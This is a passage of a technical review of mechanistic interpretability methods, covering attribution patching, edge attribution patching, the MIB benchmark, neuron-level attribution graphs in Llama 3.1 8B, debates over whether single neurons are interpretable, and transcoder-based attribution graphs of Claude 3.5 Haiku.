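| Pythia-70M | 0.507, 0.967 | 0.981, 0.986 | 0.728, 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501, 0.948 | 0.879, 0.903 | 0.695, 0.874 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717, 0.981 | 0.933, 0.965 | 0.684, 0.922 |
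| Qwen2-7B | 0.471, 0.622 | 0.395, 0.569 | 0.230, 0.549 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910, 0.952 | 0.942, 0.956 | 0.391, 0.769 |

Plain attribution patching was accurate for attention outputs in six of the eight models, and in GPT-2 small it was slightly better than RelP. It failed mainly in the residual stream and the MLPs. Patching the residual stream replaces everything earlier layers have added at that position, and the normalisation that follows responds nonlinearly to such a large change. In GPT-2 small, the estimates were especially poor for the first MLP, which acts almost as an extension of the token embedding, so patching it alters the input to all the later layers.

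RelP greatly reduced both problems, but its correlations in Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, were only 0.549 to 0.622. Only one model of that size was tested, so the cause could be its size or something else about the model.

Estimates can also correlate highly with measured effects and still be the wrong size. If the measured effects of three nodes are 4, 2 and 0, and the estimates are 2, 1 and 0, the correlation is a perfect 1 although every nonzero estimate is half what it should be. The correlations in the table support using RelP to find the important parts of a model, but they don't show that the number on an arrow predicts the effect of a patch.

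Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also built circuits for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, but RelP needed one gradient calculation instead of ten. The choice of units made a larger difference than the choice of method. About 100 sparse-autoencoder features accounted for most of the behaviour, while roughly 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half of it.

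### From nodes to edges

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) applied the gradient estimate to edges. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), scores each edge by multiplying the change in the source's output by the gradient at the target's input, then removes the edges with the lowest scores. It needs the same two runs and one backward pass, however many edges there are. Averaged over their tasks, it distinguished the edges of known circuits from other edges better than the earlier automated methods did.

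EAP is an approximation, but it beat methods that use real interventions when their results were compared with circuits that researchers had already found. This comparison therefore didn't measure how closely EAP's scores matched the effects of patching. Known circuits can also be incomplete, as the search for damaging sets of heads showed for the indirect-object circuit.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* tested circuits from EAP by ablating everything outside them. It also introduced EAP-IG, which combines EAP with integrated gradients. This method mixes the numerical representations of the original and contrasting prompts in several proportions, runs the model on each mixture and averages the gradients. Five mixtures were enough in practice. All the nodes change together, as in the original version of integrated gradients.

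The experiments used six tasks in GPT-2 small. For the indirect-object task, the contrasting prompt replaced only the second "John" with a third name. EAP and EAP-IG circuits both levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits chosen by patching each edge quickly passed 0.8. On four of the other five tasks, EAP-IG was clearly better than EAP, with a gap of at least 0.2 for naming the country of a given capital.

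EAP did worst on subject–verb agreement, where its circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. Many of the heads it selected had no inputs inside the circuit, so they could contribute nothing. The other methods avoided this problem by giving a high score to the edge from the input to the first MLP, which is essential for this task.

EAP-IG's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the measured effects on every task, and EAP's correlation was always lower. But EAP-IG's estimates of the size of the effects were not consistently closer, and EAP ranked the full set of edges more accurately. EAP-IG was better at ranking the top 50 or so edges, which was enough to produce a better circuit because most edges hardly matter.

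### High overlap with low faithfulness

Researchers often judge a new circuit by how much it overlaps with a known one. The usual measure divides the number of parts the two circuits share by the number that appear in at least one of them. Suppose a known circuit has 100 edges, and all its information passes through one of them. A new circuit with only the other 99 has an overlap of 0.99 but cannot perform the task.

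*Have Faith in Faithfulness* found a less extreme case by running two circuits on each other's tasks. One task was to name a capital's country, and the other to name a category, such as "gems" for diamonds. The circuits had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had only 0.2 on the category task. The category circuit was much larger, which probably helped it do both.

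Node overlap and faithfulness had a correlation of 0.86 across all pairs of tasks. Most of this correlation is unsurprising, since circuits with almost nothing in common can't replace each other and nearly identical ones can. For the pairs in between, overlap was a poor predictor of whether one circuit could replace the other.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The results from before 2025 are now mainly of historical interest as a ranking of methods. Most came from small models, and the studies used different prompts, ablations and measures. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), standardised the comparison. It has fixed pairs of prompts for four tasks, including the indirect-object task, and tests models with up to 8 billion parameters.

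The benchmark measures faithfulness as

(circuit − empty circuit) / (full model − empty circuit)

where each term is a logit difference, and the empty circuit is the model with everything ablated. It does this for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. One score is the average faithfulness over these sizes, and the other is the average distance from 1. They treat parts that oppose the right answer differently. If a circuit omits such parts and reaches a faithfulness of 1.2, the first score rewards it, and the second counts an error of 0.2. An explanation of what the model really does should include the opposing heads, so the second score is more relevant to attribution graphs.

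The table gives this second score for the indirect-object task, as Mueller and colleagues reported it in April 2025. Lower is better.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Activation patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| EAP-IG, mixing the prompts | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, mixing the activations | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Attribution patching of nodes | 0.36 | 0.31 |

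The version of EAP-IG that mixes the prompts was the best method overall, but plain EAP did better in Llama-3.1 8B on the harder of two sets of school science questions, scoring 0.18 against 0.22 (lower is better). The methods that selected whole nodes did badly, partly because including a node brings in all its outgoing edges, which makes the circuit large.

EAP scored 0.03 in GPT-2 small, although the earlier study found that its circuits levelled off at a faithfulness of 0.6. The prompts differed, but the scoring alone could account for much of the apparent discrepancy. The benchmark weights circuits by the range of sizes they represent, so circuits with fewer than 5% of the edges determine only about 5% of the score. The earlier study's circuits had at most 1,000 edges, or 3% of the total, and a faithfulness shortfall of 0.4 over that range adds only about 0.012 to the score. A method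 can therefore score well on the benchmark even if its circuits are poor at sizes small enough for a person to read.

Patching each edge measures its exact effect, but this method scored only 0.49 in Qwen. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for it because it is slow. They also point out that it tests edges one at a time, while the benchmark ablates many together.

Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) show in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* that, for small changes, the interaction between two edges into the same component is approximately the product of the change along each edge and the curvature of the output at that component's input. Suppose two edges each supply 0.5 to a component that squares its input, so its output is 1. Ablating either edge alone lowers the output by 0.75, but ablating both lowers it by 1 instead of 1.5. The difference of 0.5 is the product of the two changes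 and the curvature, 0.5 × 0.5 × 2.

Tan and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to score edges while taking their neighbours into account. On 16 test cases with known circuits, its median score for separating the circuit's edges from the others was 0.946, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Without information about neighbours, the median was 0.926. They describe the method as competitive with ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG, which they ran on the same cases, but do not claim it is the best.

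### Zero, an average or another prompt

All these methods need a baseline, and the choice of baseline can change a node's measured effect severalfold. Suppose a node's activation is 11 when the answer is "Mary" and 9 when it is "John", and the output is the activation minus 10. On a "Mary" sentence the output is 1. Replacing the activation with its average of 10 lowers the output by 1, and replacing it with the "John" value lowers it by 2. Setting it to zero lowers the output by 11, 10 of which comes from removing a constant that is the same for both names.

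Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, perhaps for this reason, and used averages instead. They averaged over sentences with three different names to remove the information that a name is repeated, which an average over indirect-object sentences would preserve. They also averaged within each template, because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a noun in another.

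When the patched activations come from a contrasting prompt, the measured effect depends on which words differ between the prompts. Each activation in GPT-2 depends only on the current and earlier tokens, so changing only the second "John" can't affect any activation before it. The previous-token heads act just after the first "John", so patching them there replaces each activation with an identical one, and the measured effect is exactly zero. The same heads have a clear effect when all the names change, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

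Wang and colleagues used this dependence to discover what the S-inhibition heads communicate. These heads might tell the name movers which name to avoid, which position to avoid, or both. The researchers patched the heads' outputs from sentences designed to change one kind of information at a time, and measured the logit difference:

| Information about the name | Position unchanged | Position reversed |
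|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Patching these four heads lowered the logit difference by between 1.10 and 6.71, depending on the contrasting sentence. Reversing the position lowered it more than reversing the name. A single number for the heads' contribution therefore means little unless the contrasting sentence is reported with it.

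The direction of the patch also matters. Researchers can put an activation from the contrasting prompt into the original run, which Kramár and colleagues describe as a test of whether the node is necessary, or put the original activation into the contrasting run, which they describe as a test of whether it is sufficient. In the small network where either node keeps the output at 1, ablating one node changes nothing, but restoring one node when both are at zero raises the output from 0 to 1. In the network that multiplies its two nodes, ablating either node removes the whole output, and restoring only one brings none of it back.

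In 2022 Lawrence Chan and colleagues advised against zero ablation, because a value the model never normally encounters may break it even if the node is unimportant. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* reports this advice and suggests that average values would give results similar to contrasting prompts. On the benchmark's indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, however, EAP scored 0.28 with averages and 0.03 with contrasting prompts, where lower is better. Part of the difference arises because Mueller and colleagues evaluated every circuit with contrasting prompts, which favours circuits found in the same way. They also tried both versions on a network they had trained to contain a known circuit, where they could compare the edges directly without ablating anything. Averages did slightly better in that test, scoring 0.78 against 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

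## Neuron graphs in Llama 3.1 8B

Most of the nodes in the GPT-2 small experiments were attention heads and whole MLPs, and Wang and colleagues did not explain the MLPs. Arora and colleagues drew graphs whose nodes are the individual neurons inside the MLPs of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024. The model has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, about 459,000 in all. Because the nodes are part of the model itself, these graphs need no transcoder and have no error nodes. However, many researchers had given up on interpreting single neurons because they found them too confusing.

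### Reading neurons before the output projection

Each neuron in Llama's MLPs calculates two numbers from the residual stream, using a separate set of weights for each. It passes the first number, the gate, through the SiLU function and multiplies the result by the second number. If the gate is 2 and the second number is −3, SiLU turns the gate into 1.76, and the neuron's activation is 1.76 × −3 = −5.28. Activations can therefore be strongly positive or strongly negative, and researchers often describe a neuron's positive and negative sides, or poles, separately.

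The output projection then multiplies each neuron's activation by a fixed vector of 4,096 numbers and sums the results, and the MLP writes this sum to the residual stream. Earlier comparisons between neurons and sparse-autoencoder features used the projection's 4,096 outputs, whereas Arora and colleagues used its inputs, the 14,336 neuron activations.

For example, suppose the residual stream has only four numbers and a single neuron in the MLP is active. Its activation is 2 and its vector is (1, −1, 1, 1), so the MLP's output is (2, −2, 2, 2). A graph needs only one node to represent everything the MLP did before the projection, but four nodes after it, and every other neuron in the layer may write to the same four numbers.

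The numbers after the projection are also arbitrary, because rotating the coordinates of the residual stream and adjusting the weights that read from it and write to it would leave the network's behaviour unchanged. Rotating the activations would change the behaviour, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Arora and colleagues think this difference is why the activations give smaller circuits.

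### Frozen factors and halved gradients

To score the neurons, they used RelP, whose estimates had agreed well with activation patching in most of the smaller models. They froze the normalisation divisors and the SiLU factors, as Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did, and the attention weights as well. The only nonlinear step left is the multiplication inside each neuron, where RelP halves the gradient. Suppose the gate is 2x and the second number is 3x, with x = 1. The frozen SiLU factor is 0.88, so the activation is 0.88 × 2x × 3x = 5.28x², or 5.28. The gradient with respect to x is 10.56, twice the activation, because x enters the product twice. Halving it gives 5.28, which is how much the activation falls if x is set to 0.

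Arora and colleagues prove that this half rule makes the contributions add up to the output when the baseline is zero. Without the rule, a contribution would double at every MLP it passed through, so a path through three MLPs would be counted eight times.

The rule gives the correct total but can still give the wrong effect for a single ablation, as in the gating network worked by hand. Because the attention weights are frozen, the rule also gives a neuron no attribution for changing which word a later head attends to.

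### Arrows for direct effects

The arrows between neurons show only direct effects, because Arora and colleagues stop the gradient at every MLP between the source and the target. If the arrows showed total effects, the graph would count indirect contributions twice. What A adds to B through C would be included in the arrow from A to B and again in the arrows from A to C and from C to B. Attention heads are not nodes in these graphs, so a "direct" effect may still pass through heads that carry information from one word to another.

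They then rescale each arrow to show how much of the final output flows along it. If A supplies 1.5 of B's activation of 3, and B contributes 0.8 to the output, the arrow from A to B is 0.4, or half of B's contribution. The ratio is the same if A supplies -1.5 of an activation of -3, which is useful for neurons whose activations can be positive or negative.

### Subject–verb agreement

The first experiment tested whether a small set of neurons controls which verb form the model predicts. After "The athlete that the managers like", the model should give "does" a higher probability than "do". Changing "athlete" to "athletes" makes "do" correct, and the changed sentence provides the baseline. For each of four kinds of sentence, Arora and colleagues scored the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the resulting circuits on 40 new pairs.

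The researchers counted the same neuron at two positions in a sentence as two nodes. They kept the highest-scoring nodes as the circuit, set all the others to their averages, and measured how much of the logit difference between the two verb forms remained. They also ablated the circuit itself to measure its completeness.

When integrated gradients was used to score nodes, circuits made of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than those made of MLP outputs, but still somewhat larger than circuits of sparse-autoencoder features. RelP closed this remaining gap and achieved near-perfect faithfulness and completeness with about 200 neurons. MLP activations also gave far smaller circuits than MLP outputs in the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models.

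Good scores on both faithfulness and completeness rule out a mistake that faithfulness alone would miss, which is omitting a node that can maintain the output by itself. In the small network where either of two nodes can keep the output at 1, a circuit containing only h₁ has a perfect faithfulness of 1. But ablating h₁ leaves the output at 1, so the circuit's completeness is also 1, when the ideal is 0. The agreement circuits also scored well on completeness, so the rest of Llama could do little to determine the verb once those neurons were set to their averages. Good scores on both measures still leave some doubt, because the effects of ablating many nodes at once can cancel.

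The circuits also explain only part of the model's prediction. The 200 neurons account for the choice between two forms of a verb, but not for the prediction that a verb should come next, because setting a neuron to its average preserves whatever the test sentences have in common.

Many of the neurons had a recognisable role. In a 500-node circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", the important neurons at the subject were mostly in the middle layers and responded to whether a noun was singular or plural. Those at the last word were in late layers and related to the verb. Researchers who looked at the texts that activate one layer 17 neuron found that it responds to plural nouns in several languages, but its automatically written description mentions only "words indicating qualities or categories". Even when a graph includes the right neuron, the neuron's label can mislead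 readers who rely on it.

RelP's advantage seems to depend on having neurons as nodes. On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, where the nodes are attention heads and whole MLPs, RelP and plain edge attribution patching had the same average error of 0.08 across five tasks in Llama 3.1.

### How the arrows were tested

A graph contains both important neurons and the arrows between them. To test the arrows, Arora and colleagues calculated those between the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and kept the largest arrows. They dropped any neuron left without incoming or outgoing arrows, then measured faithfulness and completeness as before.

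Edges for direct effects did better than those for total effects or those from integrated gradients. They reached over 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 edges. Arora and colleagues describe this as 10% of the candidates, but they also give a figure of up to 500,000 candidates for each example, which would make it at least 20%. Either way, the graph has far too many edges for a person to read.

The test is also weaker than it looks because it still ablates whole neurons, so the arrows affect the result only by determining which neurons stay in the circuit. A graph with the arrows A → C and B → D keeps the same four neurons as a graph with the arrows A → D and B → C. Both therefore get the same score, even if one has every connection wrong.

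Path patching from A to C could distinguish the two graphs by showing whether C responds as the arrow implies. The 36,000 interventions described earlier, on graphs of conversations, were a comparison of this kind, but they tested learned features in another model.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The second experiment used Meta's instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. Arora and colleagues asked it, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, but it writes only the answer. Jack Lindsey and colleagues had already studied this question in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using learned features.

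There was no contrasting prompt this time, so the baseline was zero. The graph included every neuron that contributed at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the five most likely next tokens. This gave 257 neurons, from which the researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups:

| Group | Neurons | Example of what activates or describes them |
|---|---|---|
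| Capital | 6 | Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | – |
| Say a capital | 4 | descriptions that include the word "capital" |
| Say Austin | 3 | words ending in "un" |

The groups matched the ones found in Claude, even though the models and the kinds of node were different. This match is weaker evidence than a blind grouping would have given, because the researchers knew which groups they hoped to find. They also left 234 neurons out of the diagram.

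They also removed 12 neurons by hand before drawing these graphs, because these neurons appeared on every dataset and at many positions. The zero baseline probably made this necessary, because a neuron whose activation never changes can have a large contribution when measured against zero. Its contribution would be zero if measured against its average activation. Hohman and colleagues had to remove five always-active channels from Summit for a similar reason.

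To test the groups, Arora and colleagues steered them one at a time, multiplying each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4, and looked at the model's most likely answer. Steering five of the six groups changed that answer, generally in a way that fit their labels. When the researchers suppressed the Texas neurons, for instance, the model named the capital of a different state. Steering the "state" group didn't change the top answer. Another part of the network may do the same job, or the group may matter less than its scores suggest.

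A single neuron in the "say a capital" group had a surprisingly large effect. On most of 50 questions about different cities, scaling its activation by some factor from 0 to 2 switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". This suggests that the model had already computed the state and needed this neuron to get from the state to the capital.

These experiments are good evidence that the method finds neurons that matter and that some of them do what their labels suggest. They provide much less evidence about the graph's arrows, because the researchers looked only at the model's answer. Steering either the Dallas neurons or the Texas neurons would change the answer whether the real connections run from Dallas to Texas to Austin or both groups act on "Austin" separately, with no connection between them.

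One could distinguish these possibilities by ablating the Dallas neurons and checking whether the Texas neurons' activity drops by about as much as the arrow predicts. Restoring the Texas neurons to their original values should then bring back much of the preference for "Austin". Steering with a factor of −4 can't replace this test, because it pushes a neuron far beyond the range in which a gradient is likely to be accurate.

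Arora and colleagues also looked at 10,000 addition problems. For each possible last digit of the sum, they found a neuron whose contribution distinguished problems with that last digit from the others. When one problem of each kind was picked at random, the contribution differed in the same direction, either higher or lower for the problem with that digit, in at least 90% of random pairs. This helps locate relevant neurons, but it does not show which earlier neurons the digit came from.

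### An audit of neuron rankings

If the evidence for these graphs is mainly about nodes, it matters how often a node ranking picks the wrong nodes. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth et al., 2026) tested several rankings by zeroing parts of language models, including Llama 3.1 8B.

Their "neurons" are rows of weight matrices, and each row calculates one number. In an MLP, each of Arora and colleagues' neurons is the product of a gate and another number, so zeroing the row that calculates either one switches the neuron off. Zeroing a row of the output projection removes one of the 4,096 numbers that the MLP writes. Circuits that used these numbers as nodes were much larger. The audit also included rows in the attention layers.

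Eswar and colleagues ranked all the rows by importance, then zeroed the lowest-ranked 30% and, in a separate test, the highest-ranked 30%. If a ranking is good, zeroing the lowest-ranked rows should do little damage and zeroing the highest-ranked rows should do a lot. They measured damage by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model seems to be choosing among. They also checked whether each method gave the same ranking with 8 texts as with 128, since researchers often take a stable ranking as a sign of reliability.

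| Method | Stability of ranking | Perplexity, lowest 30% zeroed | Perplexity, highest 30% zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight size times input size (Wanda) | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| Average activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 97.8 | 1.40 million |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.913 | 830.4 | 8.32 million |
| Last two combined | 0.945 | 66.1 | 1.54 million |

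The two most stable rankings were the worst because they consistently marked essential rows as unimportant. Layer-wise relevance propagation, the older method from which RelP gets its half rule, was the least stable but far better at finding rows that could be removed with little harm to the model. An attribution graph therefore still needs to be tested by ablation, even when different samples of text produce the same graph.

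In the second part of the audit, Eswar and colleagues looked for rows that made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests but not with similar harmless ones. They zeroed these rows to see whether the model would refuse more often. As a control, they zeroed the same number of randomly chosen rows in each layer.

The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B originally refused 48.8% of requests involving hate. Zeroing the 2% of rows chosen by relevance propagation raised this to 81.4%, whereas zeroing the random rows lowered it to 27.4%, so the choice of rows mattered and not just the choice of layers. Medical and legal requests required zeroing 10% of the rows, which ruined the model's ability to solve maths problems. Even for hate and crime, the edited models refused many more harmless requests that sounded harmful.

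Integrated gradients also produced more refusals, but it chose almost entirely different rows. Of all the rows either method chose, both chose only 3 to 6%. Eswar and colleagues conclude that many different sets of rows are sufficient to make the model refuse, and explicitly do not claim that any set is necessary. A graph based on either method could pass their test, so a reader who saw only one might mistake it for the mechanism.

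### The older case against neurons

A correct ranking of neurons is of limited use if nobody can understand the top ones. The best-known example is a neuron in an image classifier that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Language models seemed even harder to interpret, given two 2023 results that Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Researchers at Anthropic scored the median neuron of a small language model 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an automated project at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

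Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect features of a text from a model's activations, and found that single neurons were highly informative about some features. But *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that, in the image classifier AlexNet, explanations based on neurons did worse than ones based on principal components, which are combinations of neurons that vary together.

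Superposition became the leading explanation for why neurons respond to unrelated concepts, and researchers turned to learned features to separate those concepts. But *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a neuron can respond to unrelated concepts without superposition. Suppose one concept sets two neurons to (1, 1) and another sets them to (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both concepts, but there are no more concepts than neurons, and the concepts' directions are at right angles. Adding and subtracting the two activations separates the concepts perfectly.

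### New evidence about single neurons

In his October 2026 essay, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread the original evidence. He retrained the image classifier InceptionV1 with later improvements in network design, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99 to 100%. He concludes that flaws in the old design, made worse by weak tools, caused most of the confusion.

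He also thinks that many neurons in language models only appear to mix unrelated concepts. One neuron learned to detect "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the original letters. Anyone who saw only the first and last stages might think the pairing was arbitrary. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, but he warns that the figure depends on how many weak activations are counted and what counts as a single job.

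In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran more direct tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs. They classified neurons by their connections to other parts of the network and by the texts that activate them. Most neurons had a single role or one role that mattered far more than the rest.

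They then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and tested whether another model could use it to predict the neuron's behaviour. The predictions distinguished passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, because even a vague description such as "American places" would separate passages about Colorado from most other writing. In a harder test, the researchers ablated a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

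*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons contribute instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B raises the score of the word "John" both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The name is all the two questions have in common, but the neuron's automatic description doesn't mention it.

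*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains this by the output projection, through which a neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its current activation. A neuron can become active for many reasons, but it always pushes later layers in the same direction or the opposite one. The same pair of studies found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

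These figures depend on the Jacobian lens, a tool that translates vectors into words using gradients averaged over many positions in many texts. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that some positions contribute very noisy gradients, and that an improved version of the lens gives better readings. So the finding that a neuron has one meaning depends partly on the lens.

The two sides also use different standards. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists several criteria for saying that a unit has a single meaning, including responding to a coherent set of inputs and having a single causal role. The "John" neuron seems to fail the first and pass the second. The causal role is more important for interpreting an arrow that leads out of a neuron, but to interpret one that leads in, a reader also needs to know why the neuron became active on this particular input.

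### How many neurons a graph would need

Even if each neuron is readable, a graph would be hard to understand if every prediction required too many of them. Tigges and colleagues found that ablating the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the experts chosen for each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. This suggests that a graph can leave out most neurons.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, replied on the forum LessWrong with measurements from 23 open models. The study pointed out that Goodfire's model also has a shared expert, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues had left intact. Counting its neurons raised the share that the model had to keep from 7.8% to about 18% under Goodfire's rule, or 12% if all the active neurons were ranked together.

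The more serious objection is that the number of neurons needed can grow even as the percentage falls. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed to stay within the same 2.9% fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

This is consistent with the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found for subject–verb agreement. Their circuit only had to preserve the choice between two verb forms, with every other neuron held at its average. The larger figures are for the neurons needed to preserve the model's predictions on ordinary text, with every other neuron set to zero. A graph of a narrow behaviour can therefore be small even if a graph of everything the model does on one token has to be large.

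Average loss also reveals little about rare events. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that one purpose of interpretability is to explain unexpected behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so the choice of prompts matters. Suppose weak activations are essential on one token in 10,000, and ablating them raises the loss on that token by 5 nats. The average loss would rise by only 0.0005 nats, and a researcher who relied on it would leave those neurons out of the graph.

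## Attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku and an 18-layer model

The nodes of a neuron graph are parts of the network itself, but they can be hard to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues instead drew graphs of a more readable replacement model, so they had to check how well those graphs describe the original. They studied 18L, a research transformer with 18 layers, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Most of the measurements come from 18L, so they are only indirect evidence about the best-known examples, which come from Haiku.

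### From a transcoder to a copy of the model

The replacement model has a cross-layer transcoder in place of the original's MLPs. Each feature's input is the dot product of a fixed vector with the residual stream at one layer. If the input is above a threshold, it becomes the feature's activation; otherwise the activation is zero. The feature then contributes to the MLP output at its own layer and every later layer, using a separate vector for each. Training adjusts the vectors to bring the features' combined contributions close to the original MLPs' outputs, with a penalty for having many features active at once.

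The largest transcoder for 18L had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active per token, and its reconstruction error was about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token and a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

Letting features write to several layers shortens the graph. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a seven-step path containing only Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced this path with features in the first layer. But the longer graph also showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then reinforcing each other. If the original model does this too, the shorter graph describes the wrong mechanism, even though it is easier to read.

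Ameisen and colleagues first replaced all of 18L's MLPs with the transcoder. The resulting model's most likely next token matched 18L's on 50% of a set of prompts. They excluded the easiest predictions by choosing prompts on which 18L predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence. Errors also build up in this test, because an error in one layer changes the input to the next.

A model whose output differs from the original's half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. The researchers therefore make a separate copy for each prompt they study. They record the original's attention patterns and normalisation divisors on that prompt and hold them fixed in the copy. They also add the difference between each MLP's output and the transcoder's output back as a constant. The copy's activations and outputs then match the original's exactly, but only on that prompt.

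### Why the arrows always add up

With the attention patterns and divisors fixed, everything between one feature's output and another feature's input is multiplication by constants and addition. The residual stream that a feature t reads is therefore a sum of contributions from the tokens, the earlier features and the error terms. The dot product that gives t's input splits into the same parts:

input of t = Σ aₛ × wₛₜ

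Here aₛ is the activation of source s, and wₛₜ is the virtual weight from s to t. Each term is one arrow in the graph. Tokens and error terms have the same kind of arrow, but without a separate activation.

For example, suppose an MLP outputs 5 and t receives this output with a weight of 0.5. The transcoder predicts 4 with a single feature, so the error term is 1. The arrow from the feature is 2 and the arrow from the error node is 0.5, which adds up to the correct input of 2.5. If the transcoder had learned nothing and predicted 0, the error term would be 5 and its arrow would be 2.5. The total would still be correct, so it can't be used to distinguish a good transcoder from an untrained one.

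We also can't tell from the total what happens after a change. Suppose someone alters an earlier node and the transcoder's prediction falls from 4 to 2. The error term stays at 1, so the copy's output falls from 5 to 3. The original MLP might also give 3, or just as well 5 or 0.

### Pruning the graph

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. To decide which to keep, Ameisen and colleagues calculate each node's influence on the output. They take the absolute value of every arrow and divide the arrows into each node by their total, so that each becomes a share. The influence along a path is the product of its shares, and a node's influence is the sum over all its paths. If A is the matrix of shares, the influences are

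A + A² + A³ + …

By default, the researchers keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the arrows responsible for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves one in 10 nodes and one in 500 arrows. They then group the remaining features by hand.

Influence has no sign, so it can be large even when ablation has no effect. In the cancellation network worked by hand, h₁ had arrows of 5 to the output y and 5 to h₂, which had an arrow of −5 to y. In absolute value, half of y's input comes directly from h₁ and half from h₂, whose own input comes entirely from h₁. The influence of h₁ is therefore ½ + ½ × 1 = 1, the maximum, although ablating it leaves y unchanged.

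The same shares can measure how much a graph depends on error nodes. One graph of 18L had a completeness score of 0.80, so about 80% of the inputs to important nodes came from features or tokens instead of error nodes. (The ideal for this score is 1, unlike circuit completeness.) However, only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the tokens, because paths stop at error nodes.

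### Making the same change in the copy and the original

To test a graph, the researchers change a feature's contribution to the original model's MLPs over a chosen range of layers. They calculate the altered MLP outputs in advance and hold them fixed within that range, then let the later layers respond. If they didn't fix these outputs, they might count an effect twice, because the change in layer 2 may already cause the change they make in layer 3. They keep the attention patterns at their original values throughout.

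This procedure makes some successes almost automatic. Suppose a graph contains the path A → B → C. If the researchers remove A's output and hold everything between A and B fixed, B has to change by about the amount shown on the arrow from A to B. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the fall in B follows from the setup, so the real test is whether C falls as well.

In their main numerical test, the researchers ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and measured how much the activations of later features changed. The influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. They don't say which model they used. This is good evidence that a graph can rank pairs of features by the size of the effect, but the correlation probably includes some pairs for which influence and effect were nearly guaranteed to agree. The test also ignored the direction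 of each effect. Influence predicted an ablation's effect on the model's output better than the direct arrow or the feature's activation did.

In a stricter test, the researchers disturbed 18L and its copy in the same way, for instance by changing a feature, and compared the resulting changes in the models' whole states at each later layer. One layer after the disturbance, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The normalised squared error was about 0.4, where 0 means that they are identical. Two equally long changes with a cosine similarity of 0.8 would have an error of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the difference in direction could account for all of the error.

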